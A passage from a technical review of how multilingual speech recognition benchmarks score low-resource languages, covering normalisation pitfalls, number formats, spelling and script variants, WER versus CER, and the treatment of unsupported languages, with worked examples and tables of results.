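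The routine cut the original model's raw WER from 93.3% to 51.8% on Tamil and from 287.4% to 135.2% on Malayalam. Both languages build long words out of many parts, so a single word can break in several places. Some of the reduction is legitimate, because the routine also removes punctuation. Manohar and colleagues didn't test removing only punctuation, so the exact share is unknown. But if removing punctuation lowers WER by three to five points, as in Finnish and English, the deleted vowels and broken words probably account for most of the drop in all three Indian languages.

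The routine also damages text in some African languages. Unicode has no single character for the Yoruba "ọ́", which has both a dot and a tone mark, so NFKC leaves the tone mark as a separate character and the routine replaces it with a space. For example, "tọ́jú" (take care of) becomes "tọ jú".

Many developers copied the routine. Manohar and colleagues name Hugging Face's software library, a model from AssemblyAI, and Meta's MMS and SeamlessM4T. According to Kacprzak and Fraś, Nvidia's multilingual evaluations and the Open ASR Leaderboard still relied on Whisper's rules in 2026. The leaderboard's multilingual track covers only five European languages, all in the Latin alphabet, so it has no vowel signs for the rules to remove. *Text Normalization API*, documentation for the speech toolkit Hyperion, also still lists marks among the characters that the toolkit's basic normaliser removes.

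Recent work on Indian languages has mostly used other methods. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026), for instance, takes rules written for Hindi and applies the same steps to Telugu and Odia. But a low WER for Hindi or Tamil in an older paper may depend on the routine, and readers can only find out by checking the scoring code.

### Digits and number words

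Kacprzak and Fraś tested the effect of numbers on European Parliament speeches in English, French, Spanish, German and Polish, and on a small set of speeches from the Polish parliament. The European recordings suit this test because each has an original transcript, which mostly uses digits, and a normalised one, which uses number words. Whisper large v3 and OWSM, an open model, usually write digits. Nvidia's Canary 1B spells numbers out, and its second version mostly does too. Kacprzak and Fraś also prompted Whisper with many spelled-out numbers, which led it to spell numbers out.

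These are the word error rates for Polish in the European Parliament:

| Scoring | Whisper | Whisper with prompt | Canary 1B v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with number words, no conversion | 7.85% | 7.52% | 7.95% |
| Reference with digits, no conversion | 7.16% | 8.09% | 8.20% |
| Number words converted to digits on both sides | 6.97% | 7.23% | 7.51% |

When the reference spells out numbers and they are not converted, the prompt seems to improve Whisper's results. After conversion, the prompt makes them slightly worse, and the same reversal occurs in English. Whisper's lead over Canary is 0.10, 1.04 or 0.54 points, depending on the scoring. The four separate models kept their order in all of these English and Polish comparisons, so number formats are mainly a risk to rankings when leads are narrow. The effect can be larger where speakers mention many dates and sums, as in the Polish parliament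 speeches, where conversion lowered Whisper's WER from 15.34% to 13.32%.

The conversion has to cover both the model's output and the reference. On English, Canary 1B had a WER of 5.95% against a reference with number words when neither was converted. Converting only the output raised the WER to 6.73%, and converting both lowered it to 5.64%.

Converting number words to digits also changes the number of reference words, by different amounts in different languages. Written out, the year 1984 is one word in German and six in French after the basic routine splits the hyphens, but in digits it is one word in both. French references therefore shrink more, and each remaining error in them adds more to the error rate.

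Low-resource languages often lack a program for converting between digits and number words. Kacprzak and Fraś had to write their own even for Polish, where number words change with grammar. For Telugu and Odia, the agriculture project built its own tables of digits and number words. A builder without such a table can ask transcribers to write all numbers as words, but models that write digits will still lose points, so it helps to give a second score for only the recordings without numbers.

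### More than one correct spelling

Some languages allow so much variation in spelling that a single reference can't represent what a competent writer would produce. For *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a model's output in 22 Indian languages. The corrected transcripts had an average WER of 20.4% when scored against the original human ones. Some of this came from transcription mistakes and unclear audio, but much of it was acceptable variation in spelling and word division.

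A general rule that merges two spellings applies even where they mean different things. Bhogale and colleagues instead attached a list of acceptable forms to each word or phrase in the reference. An equivalent list in English would accept either "passbook" or "pass book" at one point in a sentence. They generated the forms with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 61 native speakers corrected them. The resulting score, the orthographically informed word error rate (OIWER), uses whichever accepted forms best match the model's output.

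Switching to OIWER lowered the error rate of the strongest model, a fine-tuned version of Nvidia's Canary, by 6.3 points on average. Its lead over Gemini shrank from 18.1 points to 11.5, and on Tamil from 17.4 to 4.3, so most of Gemini's apparent weakness in Tamil came from spelling differences. The effect also varies by language, which matters when comparing languages. Averaged over the models, error rates fell by 14.4 points for Tamil but only 5.4 for Gujarati, which has a more settled spelling.

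Gemini helped write the lists and was also one of the models tested, so the lists may favour the spellings it tends to produce. The human corrections reduce this risk but don't remove it. Checking the variants took 1.2 minutes per recording, half as long as writing a new transcript. However, the method needs a language model that works well in the language, and many low-resource languages have none. Two other Indian benchmarks, *Voice of India* (2026) and *Vimarsha* (2026), also use OIWER.

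Another option is to leave spelling variants unmerged, as *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (2026) does with common Arabic variants to show what each company's system outputs. This is reasonable for a buyer who will use the text without editing it, but the scores then measure spelling conventions as well as recognition.

### Output in the wrong script

A model can also write roughly the right sounds in an alphabet that the language doesn't use. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (Rahman, 2026) measures this with the script fidelity rate, which is the share of output characters, excluding spaces and punctuation, that belong to the expected script. The rate can be computed without a reference transcript. Rahman tested ten models on ten languages from FLEURS. In 21 of the 100 model-language pairs, under 10% of the characters were in the right script. Whisper models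 accounted for 20 of these pairs, including large v3 on Malayalam.

WER is a poor indicator of whether a model has written in the wrong script. Whisper large v2 wrote Bengali in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, but ordinary misrecognition could equally have produced its WER of 113%. On Georgian, the share of characters in the right script rose from 41% with large v2 to 99.6% with large v3, yet both versions had a WER above 68%. However, this share can't be used to detect a model that writes Arabic words for Urdu speech, because the two languages have most of their letters in common.

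Pattnayak (2026), in *SN-WER*, asks how much of the error rate comes from the script alone. Script-normalised WER (SN-WER) converts the reference R and the hypothesis H into one script with a transliteration program T, then calculates the ordinary rate:

SN-WER(R, H) = WER(T(R), T(H))

For Whisper on Odia, this lowered the error rate from 113% to 102%. The wrong script therefore explains 11 points, but the transcripts remain useless. Across five Indian languages in FLEURS, SN-WER narrowed the gaps between models by up to 12% and left their order unchanged. The effect was less consistent on Common Voice, where MMS's lead over Whisper large v3 grew from 40 points in ordinary WER to 46 points in SN-WER.

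SN-WER also seems to remove only part of the penalty for a wrong script. In one test, Pattnayak rewrote up to half the words of each hypothesis in Latin letters. WER rose by 23.4 points on average and SN-WER by 15.8. Pattnayak describes this as removing 67% of the increase, but 15.8 is 67% of 23.4, so the method removed only 33%, probably because many romanised words don't convert back to their original spelling. SN-WER can therefore still count words as errors when the model recognised them correctly.

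The main argument against SN-WER is that users need transcripts in a script they can read. Captions in Devanagari don't help someone who reads only Bengali, however accurately they record the sounds. Pattnayak accepts this and recommends reporting ordinary WER alongside SN-WER for captions, subtitles and education. SN-WER is meant for uses where the script supposedly doesn't matter, such as search or feeding text to another program.

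Using the wrong script may matter even when a transcript is going to be machine-translated. Rahman gave Google's Gemma 4 a prompt that named the expected script, then ran its transcripts through a translation program. In the six languages where Gemma had often used the wrong script, the translations improved by 5.9 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation. The prompt may also have made the transcribed words more accurate, so the change of script may not explain the whole improvement.

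For most benchmarks, the main ranking should therefore use the script that readers expect, with SN-WER used to diagnose failures. But for languages like Serbian, whose speakers commonly read both alphabets, it is fairer to convert the reference and the output to one script before computing the main score. If a model accepts a language code, supplying it often prevents output in the wrong script.

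### What three benchmarks apply

| | PazaBench | Open ASR Leaderboard | Omnilingual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Removed from both texts | Removed from both texts | Excluded from the models' character set |
| Case | Ignored | Ignored | No scoring rule given |
| Numbers | No rule given | Converted to a common form | No scoring rule given |
| Spelling | No rule given | Standardised in English | No scoring rule given |
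| Hesitations | No rule given | Removed in English | No scoring rule given |

Muchai and colleagues apply the same short list of rules to 39 languages. The list is simple and avoids most of the damage an unsuitable rule can do, but it still counts "24" and the Swahili words for it as different. Srivastav and colleagues describe a much fuller set of rules for English, based on Whisper's. Hugging Face's published code for the leaderboard's multilingual track now also normalises numbers, with separate settings for each language. Scores from before and after that change may not be comparable.

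Keren and colleagues removed punctuation at an earlier stage, along with emoji and very rare characters, from the 9,812 symbols their models can output. But in their comparisons with Whisper, USM and MMS, they don't explain how they treated punctuation in the references or in the other models' output.

### A procedure

1. Write separate rules for each language with someone who reads and writes it well. Decide which apostrophes and marks belong to the spelling, which variants are acceptable and which script readers expect. Fix the order of the rules, and apply them to both texts.

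2. Test the rules on the references before scoring any model. Count the words before and after, because a large increase means that a rule is breaking words apart. Then list the different words that have become identical and ask a native speaker to check the most frequent ones. In Hindi, either test would quickly expose Whisper's routine.

3. Publish the rules as code with a version number, since a description in a paper is rarely precise enough to reproduce a score. Pubrio's *Cantonese Voice Benchmark* attaches the version to every score and warns readers when a comparison mixes versions.

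4. Report raw and normalised scores side by side, and add intermediate steps where one rule has a large effect. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) does this for output in Arabic script and a reference in Latin script. The WER was 111.70% on the raw output, 102.36% after transliteration and 97.85% after merging similar letters. Separate scores for punctuation and capitals also help people who need readable text. In a small English test by Kuhn and Zimmermann, IBM's system had a WER of 22.0% but an error rate of 98.3% on punctuation.

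5. Release the raw outputs, with the references where their licence allows it. The Danish leaderboard publishes both for every model, along with a script that recalculates the scores under different rules. The Open ASR Leaderboard's evaluation code from Hugging Face also saves the raw texts and normalises them only when it calculates the score, while Muchai and colleagues plan to release PazaBench's outputs. If a rule later turns out to delete vowels, anyone with these files can correct the whole ranking without running a single model again.

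## Word error rate or character error rate

After preparing the transcripts, a benchmark builder has to choose an error rate for ranking the models. Word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER) share a formula, but the choice between them can change which language appears harder for a model and even which model appears better. Much of the difference arises because some languages put far more into one written word than others.

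### Where one word ends

The Swahili sentence "ninakwenda sokoni leo" means "I am going to the market today". Its first word contains the subject ("ni"), the tense ("na") and the verb ("kwenda"), so the sentence has three words where the English has seven. Suppose a model recognises every sound but writes "nina kwenda sokoni leo". The best alignment replaces "ninakwenda" with "nina" and treats "kwenda" as an insertion. With two errors and three reference words, the WER is 67%. The reference has 21 characters, counting spaces, and the model added one, so the CER is 1/21, or 4.8%.

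Another model might write "nitakwenda sokoni leo", which means "I will go to the market today". Changing the tense is a worse mistake than adding a space, but the WER is only 33%, and the CER is again 4.8%.

An ordinary mistake also raises word error rate more in a language with long words. One wrong word is a third of the Swahili sentence but a seventh of the English one. Taguchi and Chiang (2024), in *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy*, give a more extreme example from Tatar, where the single word "tanışqanıbızğa" means "to our getting to know each other".

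Spelling conventions partly determine how much goes into one word. Zulu and Southern Sotho are related and have similar grammar, but Zulu attaches small grammatical elements to the verb, while Southern Sotho writes them as separate words. "I love her" is "ngiyamthanda" in Zulu and "ke a mo rata" in Southern Sotho. If a model gets only the subject wrong, the WER is 100% in Zulu and 25% in Southern Sotho.

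This difference affects results on SimbaBench. These are averages of the scores on NCHLT that Elmadany and colleagues published for Simba-M, their fine-tuned version of MMS:

| Languages | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Joined writing (Southern Ndebele, Swati, Xhosa, Zulu) | 30.3% | 4.7% |
| Separated writing (Northern Sotho, Southern Sotho, Tswana) | 23.6% | 5.6% |

The first group looks harder by WER and easier by CER, although the model and the corpus are the same.

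In some languages, writers disagree about where to put spaces. Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues (2024), in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, give a Māori sentence that native speakers accept with either "rorohiko" or "roro hiko" ("computer"). Scoring one version against the other gives a WER of 40% and a CER of 4.2%. *Where Are We at with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* reports a similar problem with compounds such as "kiiritigɛfanga" ("judicial power"), which a model split in two. One seven-word Bambara sentence had a WER of 85.7%, or six word errors, and a CER of 5.9%. Three split compounds would be enough to cause those six errors.

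WER works worst for languages written without spaces. Japanese writers can spell "wife" as 妻 or つま. In an example from Thennal and colleagues, this difference alone gives a CER of 9.5% but a WER of 100%, because the whole sentence counts as a single word. A program can divide the text into words first, but the WER then depends on where it puts the boundaries, and many low-resource languages have no such program.

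### What human judges prefer

Thennal and colleagues tested whether WER or CER matches human judgments more closely. They took 50 Common Voice recordings in each of three languages (English, Malayalam and Arabic) and had four models transcribe them. Twenty proficient speakers per language listened to the audio, read the reference and rated each transcript from 1 to 5. The researchers then ranked each recording's four transcripts by human rating, by WER and by CER, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column shows how closely the raters agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

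| Language | WER and human ranking | CER and human ranking | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Malayalam | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Arabic | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

CER matched the human ranking more closely than WER in all three languages. For English, the researchers repeated the calculation after applying Whisper's normalisation rules. This widened CER's advantage from 0.05 to 0.15 but lowered both correlations, to 0.36 for WER and 0.51 for CER, possibly because the raters had seen punctuation and capitals that the rules removed.

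A larger English study found a similar result. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed 119 people a reference and two transcripts at a time, without audio, and asked them to choose the better transcript. The judges were unanimous on 48% of 1,000 comparisons. On those, CER matched the judges' choice 86% of the time and WER 75%. The best measure uses a language model to compare the meaning of two sentences, but its lead over CER was not statistically significant. Like OIWER, it needs a good language model for each language.

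CER's advantage may have less to do with long words than its supporters suggest. Malayalam has very long words, yet its ranking correlation improved the least of the three languages, although its direct correlation with the ratings improved the most, from 0.35 to 0.42. Another likely reason for the advantage is that CER is a finer scale. Two transcripts of a short sentence often have the same number of wrong words, and therefore the same WER, but their CERs usually differ.

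The evidence is also limited to three languages and speech read aloud, and none of the judges was using the transcripts for a task. More importantly, each study compared different transcripts of the same recording. The results support using CER to rank models within a language, but they don't show that a CER of 10% means the same thing in Malayalam as in English.

### Reasons to keep WER

People read, search for and correct whole words, and a transcript with a low CER can still get few of them right. If each character had the same independent chance of being wrong, a word of n characters would be right with probability (1 − CER)ⁿ. With a CER of 10%, 59% of five-letter words would be right but only 35% of ten-letter words. Real errors cluster in the same words, so the true figures are usually better, but CER alone isn't enough to work out the share of words that are right.

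A single character can also carry a lot of meaning. In Balti, a language with many suffixes, the fine-tuned Whisper model in *BaltiVoice* (2026) had a WER of 24.8% and a CER of 8.3%. Most of its errors were single characters at the ends of words, where suffixes mark tense and case. CER makes such errors look minor. However, some errors were confusions between nearly identical Arabic and Persian letters, and WER counts each of those as a whole wrong word.

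*From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) calls CER critical for Fongbe because one wrong diacritic can change a word's meaning. That is arguably a better reason to report WER, since one wrong diacritic barely changes a sentence's CER.

Another option is to keep words as the unit but not count acceptable joins as errors. Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, do this for Hindi, Malayalam and Kannada, and also count errors in ordinary words, punctuation, numbers and specialist terms separately. They report that their measure agrees with expert judgement where WER doesn't. The measure needs rules for each language, so it would be hard to extend to a benchmark of 40 languages.

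### Characters are not equal units either

The Korean word 한글 ("hangul", the Korean script) has two characters, each a block of three letters. If a model writes 한굴, it has one vowel wrong. The CER is 1/2, or 50%, if we count blocks, and 1/6, or 17%, if we count letters.

Taguchi and Chiang measured how much the writing system matters by fine-tuning the same model on the same speech with different kinds of transcript. Each version had 10,000 seconds of training audio, a little under three hours.

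| Language | Writing system | CER | Errors per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese characters | 62.81% | 2.65 |
| Chinese | Pinyin (Latin letters) | 9.17% | 1.01 |
| Japanese | Standard mixed script | 58.12% | 7.21 |
| Japanese | Kana (syllables) | 29.71% | 3.48 |
| Japanese | Latin letters | 17.09% | 2.91 |
| Korean | Syllable blocks | 28.21% | 2.63 |
| Korean | Separate letters | 16.72% | 3.23 |

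Two effects combine here. A Chinese character covers more speech than a Latin letter, so one misheard sound spoils a larger unit. The model also has to learn thousands of characters, many of which sound alike. To reduce the first effect, Taguchi and Chiang propose a rate of errors per second:

λ = (1/τ) × ln(1 / (1 − p))

Here p is the CER and τ is the average duration of a character in seconds. The logarithm allows for characters that contain more than one error. By this measure Korean syllable blocks score slightly better than separate letters, so their higher CER came mostly from counting errors over larger units. Chinese characters still have 2.6 times as many errors as Pinyin, so they were harder for the model.

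The measure assumes that all languages convey information at the same speed. It is also undefined when p reaches 100%, which is common for languages that a model doesn't support. For most low-resource benchmarks, it is safer not to compare CERs between scripts.

### When the two rates pick different winners

On SimbaBench, the choice of error rate decides which of the two best models, Simba-S or Simba-M, comes first. The first two rows show the published averages, and the others come from counting the 55 test sets in the full results table:

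| | Simba-S | Simba-M |
|---|---|---|
| Average WER | 41.65% | 48.11% |
| Average CER | 18.30% | 17.41% |
| Test sets with the lower WER | 45 | 10 |
| Test sets with the lower CER | 34 | 21 |

Simba-M's lead in average CER depends on two test sets. On Zulu telephone speech, Simba-S had a CER of 103.61%, compared with 10.88% for Simba-M. On Moroccan Tamazight the rates were 98.69% and 72.04%. Without these two sets, Simba-S has a slightly lower average CER. (The published averages for Simba-S don't quite match the table, whose rows average 43.0% WER and 19.5% CER, but the ranking is the same either way.)

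On 11 test sets, Simba-S has the lower WER and Simba-M the lower CER. The reverse never happens. On Igbo, for example, Simba-S has a WER of 77.73% and a CER of 34.93%, while Simba-M has 83.35% and 26.58%. The models' designs may explain this. Simba-S has a decoder that tends to produce complete words, so it may write either the right word or a quite different one. Simba-M assigns characters directly to slices of audio and may produce more words that are wrong by only a few characters.

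The Bambara benchmark has an even larger reversal. It tested 37 models on an hour of Mali's constitution, read by one man. A model made for Bambara, soloba-ctc-0.6b-v3, came first by WER and eighth by CER. Meta's MMS came third by CER and fourteenth by WER:

| Model | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| soloba-ctc-0.6b-v3 | 46.76% | 16.02% |
| MMS | 61.06% | 14.71% |

The official ranking uses the plain average of the two rates, which the Bambara benchmark presents as neutral. But these two models differ by 14.3 points in WER and only 1.3 in CER, so WER accounts for most of the difference between their averages. The online leaderboard lets users choose their own weights.

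Even the top model on PazaBench depends on whether models are ranked by CER or WER. The 7-billion-parameter LLM version of Omnilingual ASR has the lowest median CER, at 9%, compared with 10% for its variant for unseen languages. The variant leads on WER, with 32% compared with 34%.

### PazaBench and difficult scripts

Muchai and colleagues examined how closely WER and CER agree across all their combinations of model and language. Spearman's correlation was 0.64 with all the models and 0.81 without the English-only ones. They also fitted a straight line to predict CER from WER. In the Afroasiatic family, which includes Amharic, Arabic and Hausa, the actual CER averaged 14 points above the line. They conclude that complex writing systems cause the excess.

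A simpler explanation that fits the data is that most of the models can't write the script. Suppose the reference is the Amharic word ሰላም ("selam", peace) and a model writes "selam" in Latin letters. The WER is 100%, and the CER is 167% because all three Amharic characters are wrong and the model has added two more. If a model writes the Swahili word "salamu" ("greetings") as "salam", the WER is also 100%, but the CER is only 17%. In both cases the model recognized the sounds of the word fairly well.

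PazaBench's medians show much the same pattern. Across all models, the median WER was 100.0% for Afroasiatic languages and 98.9% for Niger-Congo languages, so the typical model failed on both. The median CER was 96.4% for Afroasiatic languages but 66.5% for Niger-Congo languages. Nearly all the Niger-Congo transcripts use Latin letters, so even a failed transcript has some correct characters.

Language family is also a poor proxy for script. Hausa, Kabyle, Oromo and Somali are Afroasiatic but use Latin letters in these corpora, and Oromo has one of the ten lowest CERs in the benchmark.

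A fairer test would include only models that have learned to write the language. SimbaBench offers a small one, with three Afroasiatic languages from Common Voice on which Simba-M has similar WERs:

| Language | Script | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabyle | Latin | 62.81% | 16.99% |
| Tigre | Ethiopic | 59.25% | 21.02% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 58.26% | 25.39% |

The two languages in Ethiopic script still have higher CERs, by 4 and 8 points. Most Ethiopic characters stand for a consonant and a vowel together, so words have fewer characters and each wrong character raises the CER more. That could explain the gap even if the script is no harder to learn.

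Taguchi and Chiang found mixed evidence on whether some scripts are inherently harder to transcribe. Across their main set of languages, which includes Chinese and Japanese, CER correlated strongly with the number of different characters (0.85). In 13 further languages with alphabets or similar scripts, the correlation was only 0.20 and not statistically significant. But their Arabic model had a CER of 40.59%, twice that of the worst European language in the main set. Muchai and colleagues may therefore be right about Arabic, but their analysis mostly shows which models were trained to write which scripts.

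### Counting errors in tones and sounds

Neither WER nor CER shows what kind of mistake a model makes. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, add two rates that do. They convert both texts into sounds and describe each sound by 24 features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, whether air passes through the nose and how high the tongue is. Each feature is present, absent or not applicable. After aligning the two sequences, they calculate the cost of replacing one sound with another:

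cost = features that differ / features that apply to at least one of the two sounds

The feature error rate (FER) is the total error in the alignment divided by the number of sounds in the reference. In Uneme, an endangered language of Nigeria, "p" and "b" differ in one of 13 applicable features, so confusing them counts as 1/13 of an error, or 0.08, while CER would count a full error. The tone error rate (TER) uses only the features for tone, which distinguishes words in Uneme and Yoruba.

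The researchers recorded about eight hours of Uneme from seven speakers, then trained and tested several models. These are the results for the best one on natural speech, with its scores on two other tests:

| Test set | WER | CER | FER | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 78.8% | 30.5% | 15.1% | 37.2% |
| Uneme, natural speech | 99.7% | 46.1% | 26.7% | 40.2% |
| Uneme, slow and careful speech | 162.2% | 83.7% | 51.5% | 51.0% |

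Error rates other than WER show that the Uneme model gets many sounds roughly right but has particular trouble with tone, so a developer can see what to work on. WER alone would suggest that the model had learned nothing. In one example, it got only one of seven words right, but the FER was 6.2% and the TER 21.1%.

The careful recordings came from a different speaker, who repeated selected utterances word by word. Chen, Adeleke and Downey suggest that the model did worse on these recordings because it had trained on natural speech, but the unfamiliar voice could also have contributed.

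An FER can be misleading because even unrelated sounds share many features. Replacing "b" with "s" in Uneme changes only five of the 13 features, so a completely wrong consonant still counts as 62% correct. The model's reported success in predicting nearly 74% of features is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

Both rates also need spelling that closely follows pronunciation, and TER needs references that mark tone consistently, as the new Uneme transcripts do. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) recommends using TER alongside WER and CER, and paying similar attention to click consonants in languages such as Xhosa and Zulu, where dropping one click can change a word.

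### Which rate to lead with

A builder can calculate WER and CER from the same outputs at almost no cost, so a benchmark should publish both for every dataset-language pair. The main ranking should use the rate that suits its purpose:

| Purpose or language | Lead with |
|---|---|
| Ranking models across many languages | CER |
| One language with settled word division, for people who will read, search or correct the text | WER |
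| Writing without spaces, or with unsettled word division | CER |
| A language on which most models have a WER near or above 100% | CER, with a warning that the transcripts may still be useless |
| A tone language with consistently marked references | CER or WER as above, plus TER |

If one model has the lower WER and another has the lower CER, the builder should report a split result and look at the outputs before deciding which model is better. Recalculating CER without spaces is a quick way to check for word-division errors. In the Swahili example, CER falls from 4.8% to zero, which shows that the only error was in word division. If the rate hardly changes, the model is getting letters wrong, and a native speaker can judge whether those errors are alternative spellings or different words.

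## Scoring models on languages they do not support

A benchmark of low-resource languages tests most models on some languages their developers never trained them to transcribe. The resulting error rates can be ten times as high as an ordinary bad score. The way the benchmark's builder handles these error rates can therefore affect a model's average more than its performance on the languages it supports.

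### Five options

| Option | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score blank | How well does the model do in the languages it is meant for? | Each model's average covers different languages |
| Compare only languages that all the models support | Which model is better at the job they share? | The shared set may be small and leave out the lowest-resource languages |
| Score everything and mark unsupported languages | What would a speaker of this language get today? | Readers often see only the average, which has no marks |
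| Cap scores at 100% | The same, without letting a few extreme failures dominate | It hides how badly a model fails |
| Report supported and unsupported languages apart | How good is the model, and what happens outside its range? | The two groups contain different languages for each model |

Leaving scores blank for unsupported languages favors models that support few languages. According to Elmadany and colleagues' coverage table, MMS supports the languages of 30 SimbaBench test sets. Its average WER on those sets is 65%. SeamlessM4T averages 28% on the three Afrikaans sets, so a model that did equally well on Afrikaans and supported no other language would look far better than MMS.

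SimbaBench uses the third option. The paper underlines unsupported scores in red but counts them like any others in its average row. PazaBench also scores every model on every language. Muchai and colleagues justify this as realistic because people try models on languages they weren't built for. This is a good reason to publish the scores but a weaker one for averaging them with the rest. A developer who needs Luganda should know that a model fails on it, but Luganda scores shouldn't affect a comparison between two models for Swahili.

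The most useful results table would keep every score, mark those for languages a model does not support, and give separate averages for the languages it supports and for those its main competitors also support. The table could also list the number of supported languages next to the averages as a measure of coverage.

### Whisper on SimbaBench

Whisper large v3 has an average WER of 611.91% on SimbaBench, about eight times MMS's 75.90%. We can't tell how much of Whisper's error comes from unsupported languages without knowing which languages it supports.

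Elmadany and colleagues report that Whisper supports nine African languages, which their coverage table lists as Afrikaans, Amharic, Hausa, Lingala, Malagasy, Shona, Somali, Swahili and Zulu. Zulu is probably a mistake for Yoruba, since Whisper appears to have a language code for Yoruba but not for Zulu. With that correction, SimbaBench has eight speech recognition test sets in languages Whisper supports: three for Afrikaans, two for Swahili, and one each for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. MMS also supports these five languages.

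These are the WERs under different rules. The first row shows the published averages, and the others come from the full results table. Turbo is a faster version of Whisper large v3.

| Calculation | MMS | Whisper large v3 | Whisper turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test sets, mean | 75.9% | 611.9% | 196.7% |
| All test sets, each capped at 100%, mean | 72.2% | 96.8% | about 97% |
| Eight supported test sets, mean | 54.2% | 188.5% | 103.5% |
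| Eight supported test sets, median | 45.5% | 79.8% | 84.1% |
| Eight supported test sets, each capped at 100%, mean | 51.8% | 78.2% | 80.7% |

If we take the coverage table as printed, with Zulu and without Yoruba, Whisper large v3 has a mean of 186.8% and a median of 81.9% across nine test sets, so the uncertainty about the list hardly matters here.

MMS leads in every row, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of eight to one and a half. The comparison between the two versions of Whisper changes even more. The published averages make turbo look three times as good as large v3, although Elmadany and colleagues describe turbo as slightly less accurate. Each version has the lower WER on four of the eight supported test sets. Turbo's lead in the published averages comes mostly from producing less excess text when it fails, which has some value but is not a reason to choose a recogniser for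 Swahili.

Whisper's list of supported languages only roughly separates good results from bad ones. Its mean WER on supported languages is more than twice its median because of two test sets, Amharic (432%) and Yoruba (640%). Without them, the mean would be 73%. Whisper also does about as well on Igbo, which it doesn't support, as on Hausa, which it does (112% and 111%).

A single score on an unsupported language can also noticeably change a model's average. On recordings of Wolof speakers discussing agriculture, the table lists the same results for SeamlessM4T and Whisper, a WER of 1,050.10% and a CER of 1,020.36%. This looks like a copying error, because SeamlessM4T's next highest WER on any test set is 323%. If its real WER on the Wolof recordings were 200%, its average over all test sets would fall by about 15 points.

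### Where the extra words come from

For a single recording, the number of errors can't exceed the number of words in the transcript or the reference, whichever is longer. A WER of 600% therefore means the transcript has at least six times as many words as the reference.

Repetition is what most easily produces high error rates. When the audio is unlike anything in its training data, Whisper's decoder relies more on the text it has already written. A phrase that has just appeared can then become the most likely continuation, and the model may repeat it until it reaches its length limit. This limit doesn't depend on how much the speaker said, so short recordings get the highest error rates.

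Suppose a test set has 100 recordings of eight words each. In 95 of them the model writes eight wrong words, and in the other five it gets stuck in a loop and writes 200. The errors are 95 × 8 + 5 × 200 = 1,760 against 800 reference words, so the WER is 220%. Without the five loops it would have been 100%. Loops in only about 21 of the 100 recordings would raise it to 612%.

A model's WER can also exceed 100% when it outputs words from a language it does support. If it transcribes the Zulu word "ngiyamthanda" ("I love her") as "near um tender", it makes three word errors on a one-word reference, so the WER is 300%. But the output is only slightly longer than the reference, so the CER stays below 100%. Whisper's average CER on SimbaBench was 438%, so a large part of its WER must come from transcripts that are far too long. Elmadany and colleagues don't show the transcripts, so it's unclear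 how much of the excess is repetition.

Once output runs on like this, the WER depends heavily on spelling conventions. On the South African corpus NCHLT, Whisper's WER averages 1,373% for Southern Ndebele, Swati and Xhosa, and 717% for Northern Sotho, Southern Sotho and Tswana. The average CERs are close, at 574% and 552%. The first three languages join word parts that the other three write separately, so their references contain fewer words and a similar amount of excess text gives almost twice the WER. The difference in WER is therefore almost no evidence of how well Whisper recognized speech in either group. Zulu also joins these parts, but Whisper's WER and CER for it are lower, at 648% and 244%.

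### Where to put the cap

The case for capping WER at 100% is that a transcript at 100% is already as useless as one at 1,000%. An empty transcript has a WER of exactly 100%, so the cap scores any worse output as if the model had written nothing.

The builder can cap the score of a whole test set, as in the Whisper table, or of each recording before combining them. The results can be very different. Take the same 100 recordings, but now in a language that the model knows well. It makes one mistake in each of 95 recordings and gets stuck in five, writing 200 wrong words each time:

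| Method | WER |
|---|---|
| No cap | 137% |
| Cap on the test set | 100% |
| Cap on each recording | 17% |

The last figure best describes a model that is usually right and occasionally produces nonsense. Capping the score for the whole test set at 100% makes such a model look as bad as one that never gets a word right. The cap also removes nearly all differences between models on unsupported languages. In SimbaBench, Whisper large v3 would score 100% on 50 of the 55 test sets in the table.

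Capping each recording's error rate at 100% still hides a fault. Someone who receives 200 words of nonsense has to notice and delete them, while an empty line takes little time to deal with. A benchmark that caps error rates should therefore also report the share of recordings that exceeded 100% and publish the uncapped rates.

### Comparing models on shared languages

When Keren and colleagues compared Omnilingual ASR with Whisper, they avoided this problem by using only the languages that Whisper supports, which include 81 of the 102 in FLEURS. This favors Whisper, because Omnilingual ASR's main selling point is its support for languages that Whisper lacks.

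The shared languages also tend to be easier. The largest Omnilingual model has an average CER of 5.6% on the 81 shared languages and 6.2% on all 102, which implies an average of about 8.5% on the other 21. Comparing models only on shared languages therefore means testing both on relatively easy ones.

Averages can mislead even on these 81 languages. The smallest Omnilingual model, with 300 million parameters, has an average CER of 11.8%, about half of Whisper large v3's 22.6%, but it beats Whisper in only 37 of the languages. Whisper does better in more languages but very badly in some of those it officially covers, which Keren and colleagues describe as a long set of poorly supported languages. Neither the average nor the number of languages won shows which model is better for a particular language, but the second number does show that the model with the lower average isn't better in every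 language.

For the ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge, Chen and colleagues instead divided each model's results by whether its training data had included the language. They did this for Whisper and OWSM, an open model of similar design, and reported these CERs:

| Test | Languages | Whisper large v3 | OWSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Seen | 40.7% | 26.0% |
| Main test | Unseen | 76.2% | 69.3% |
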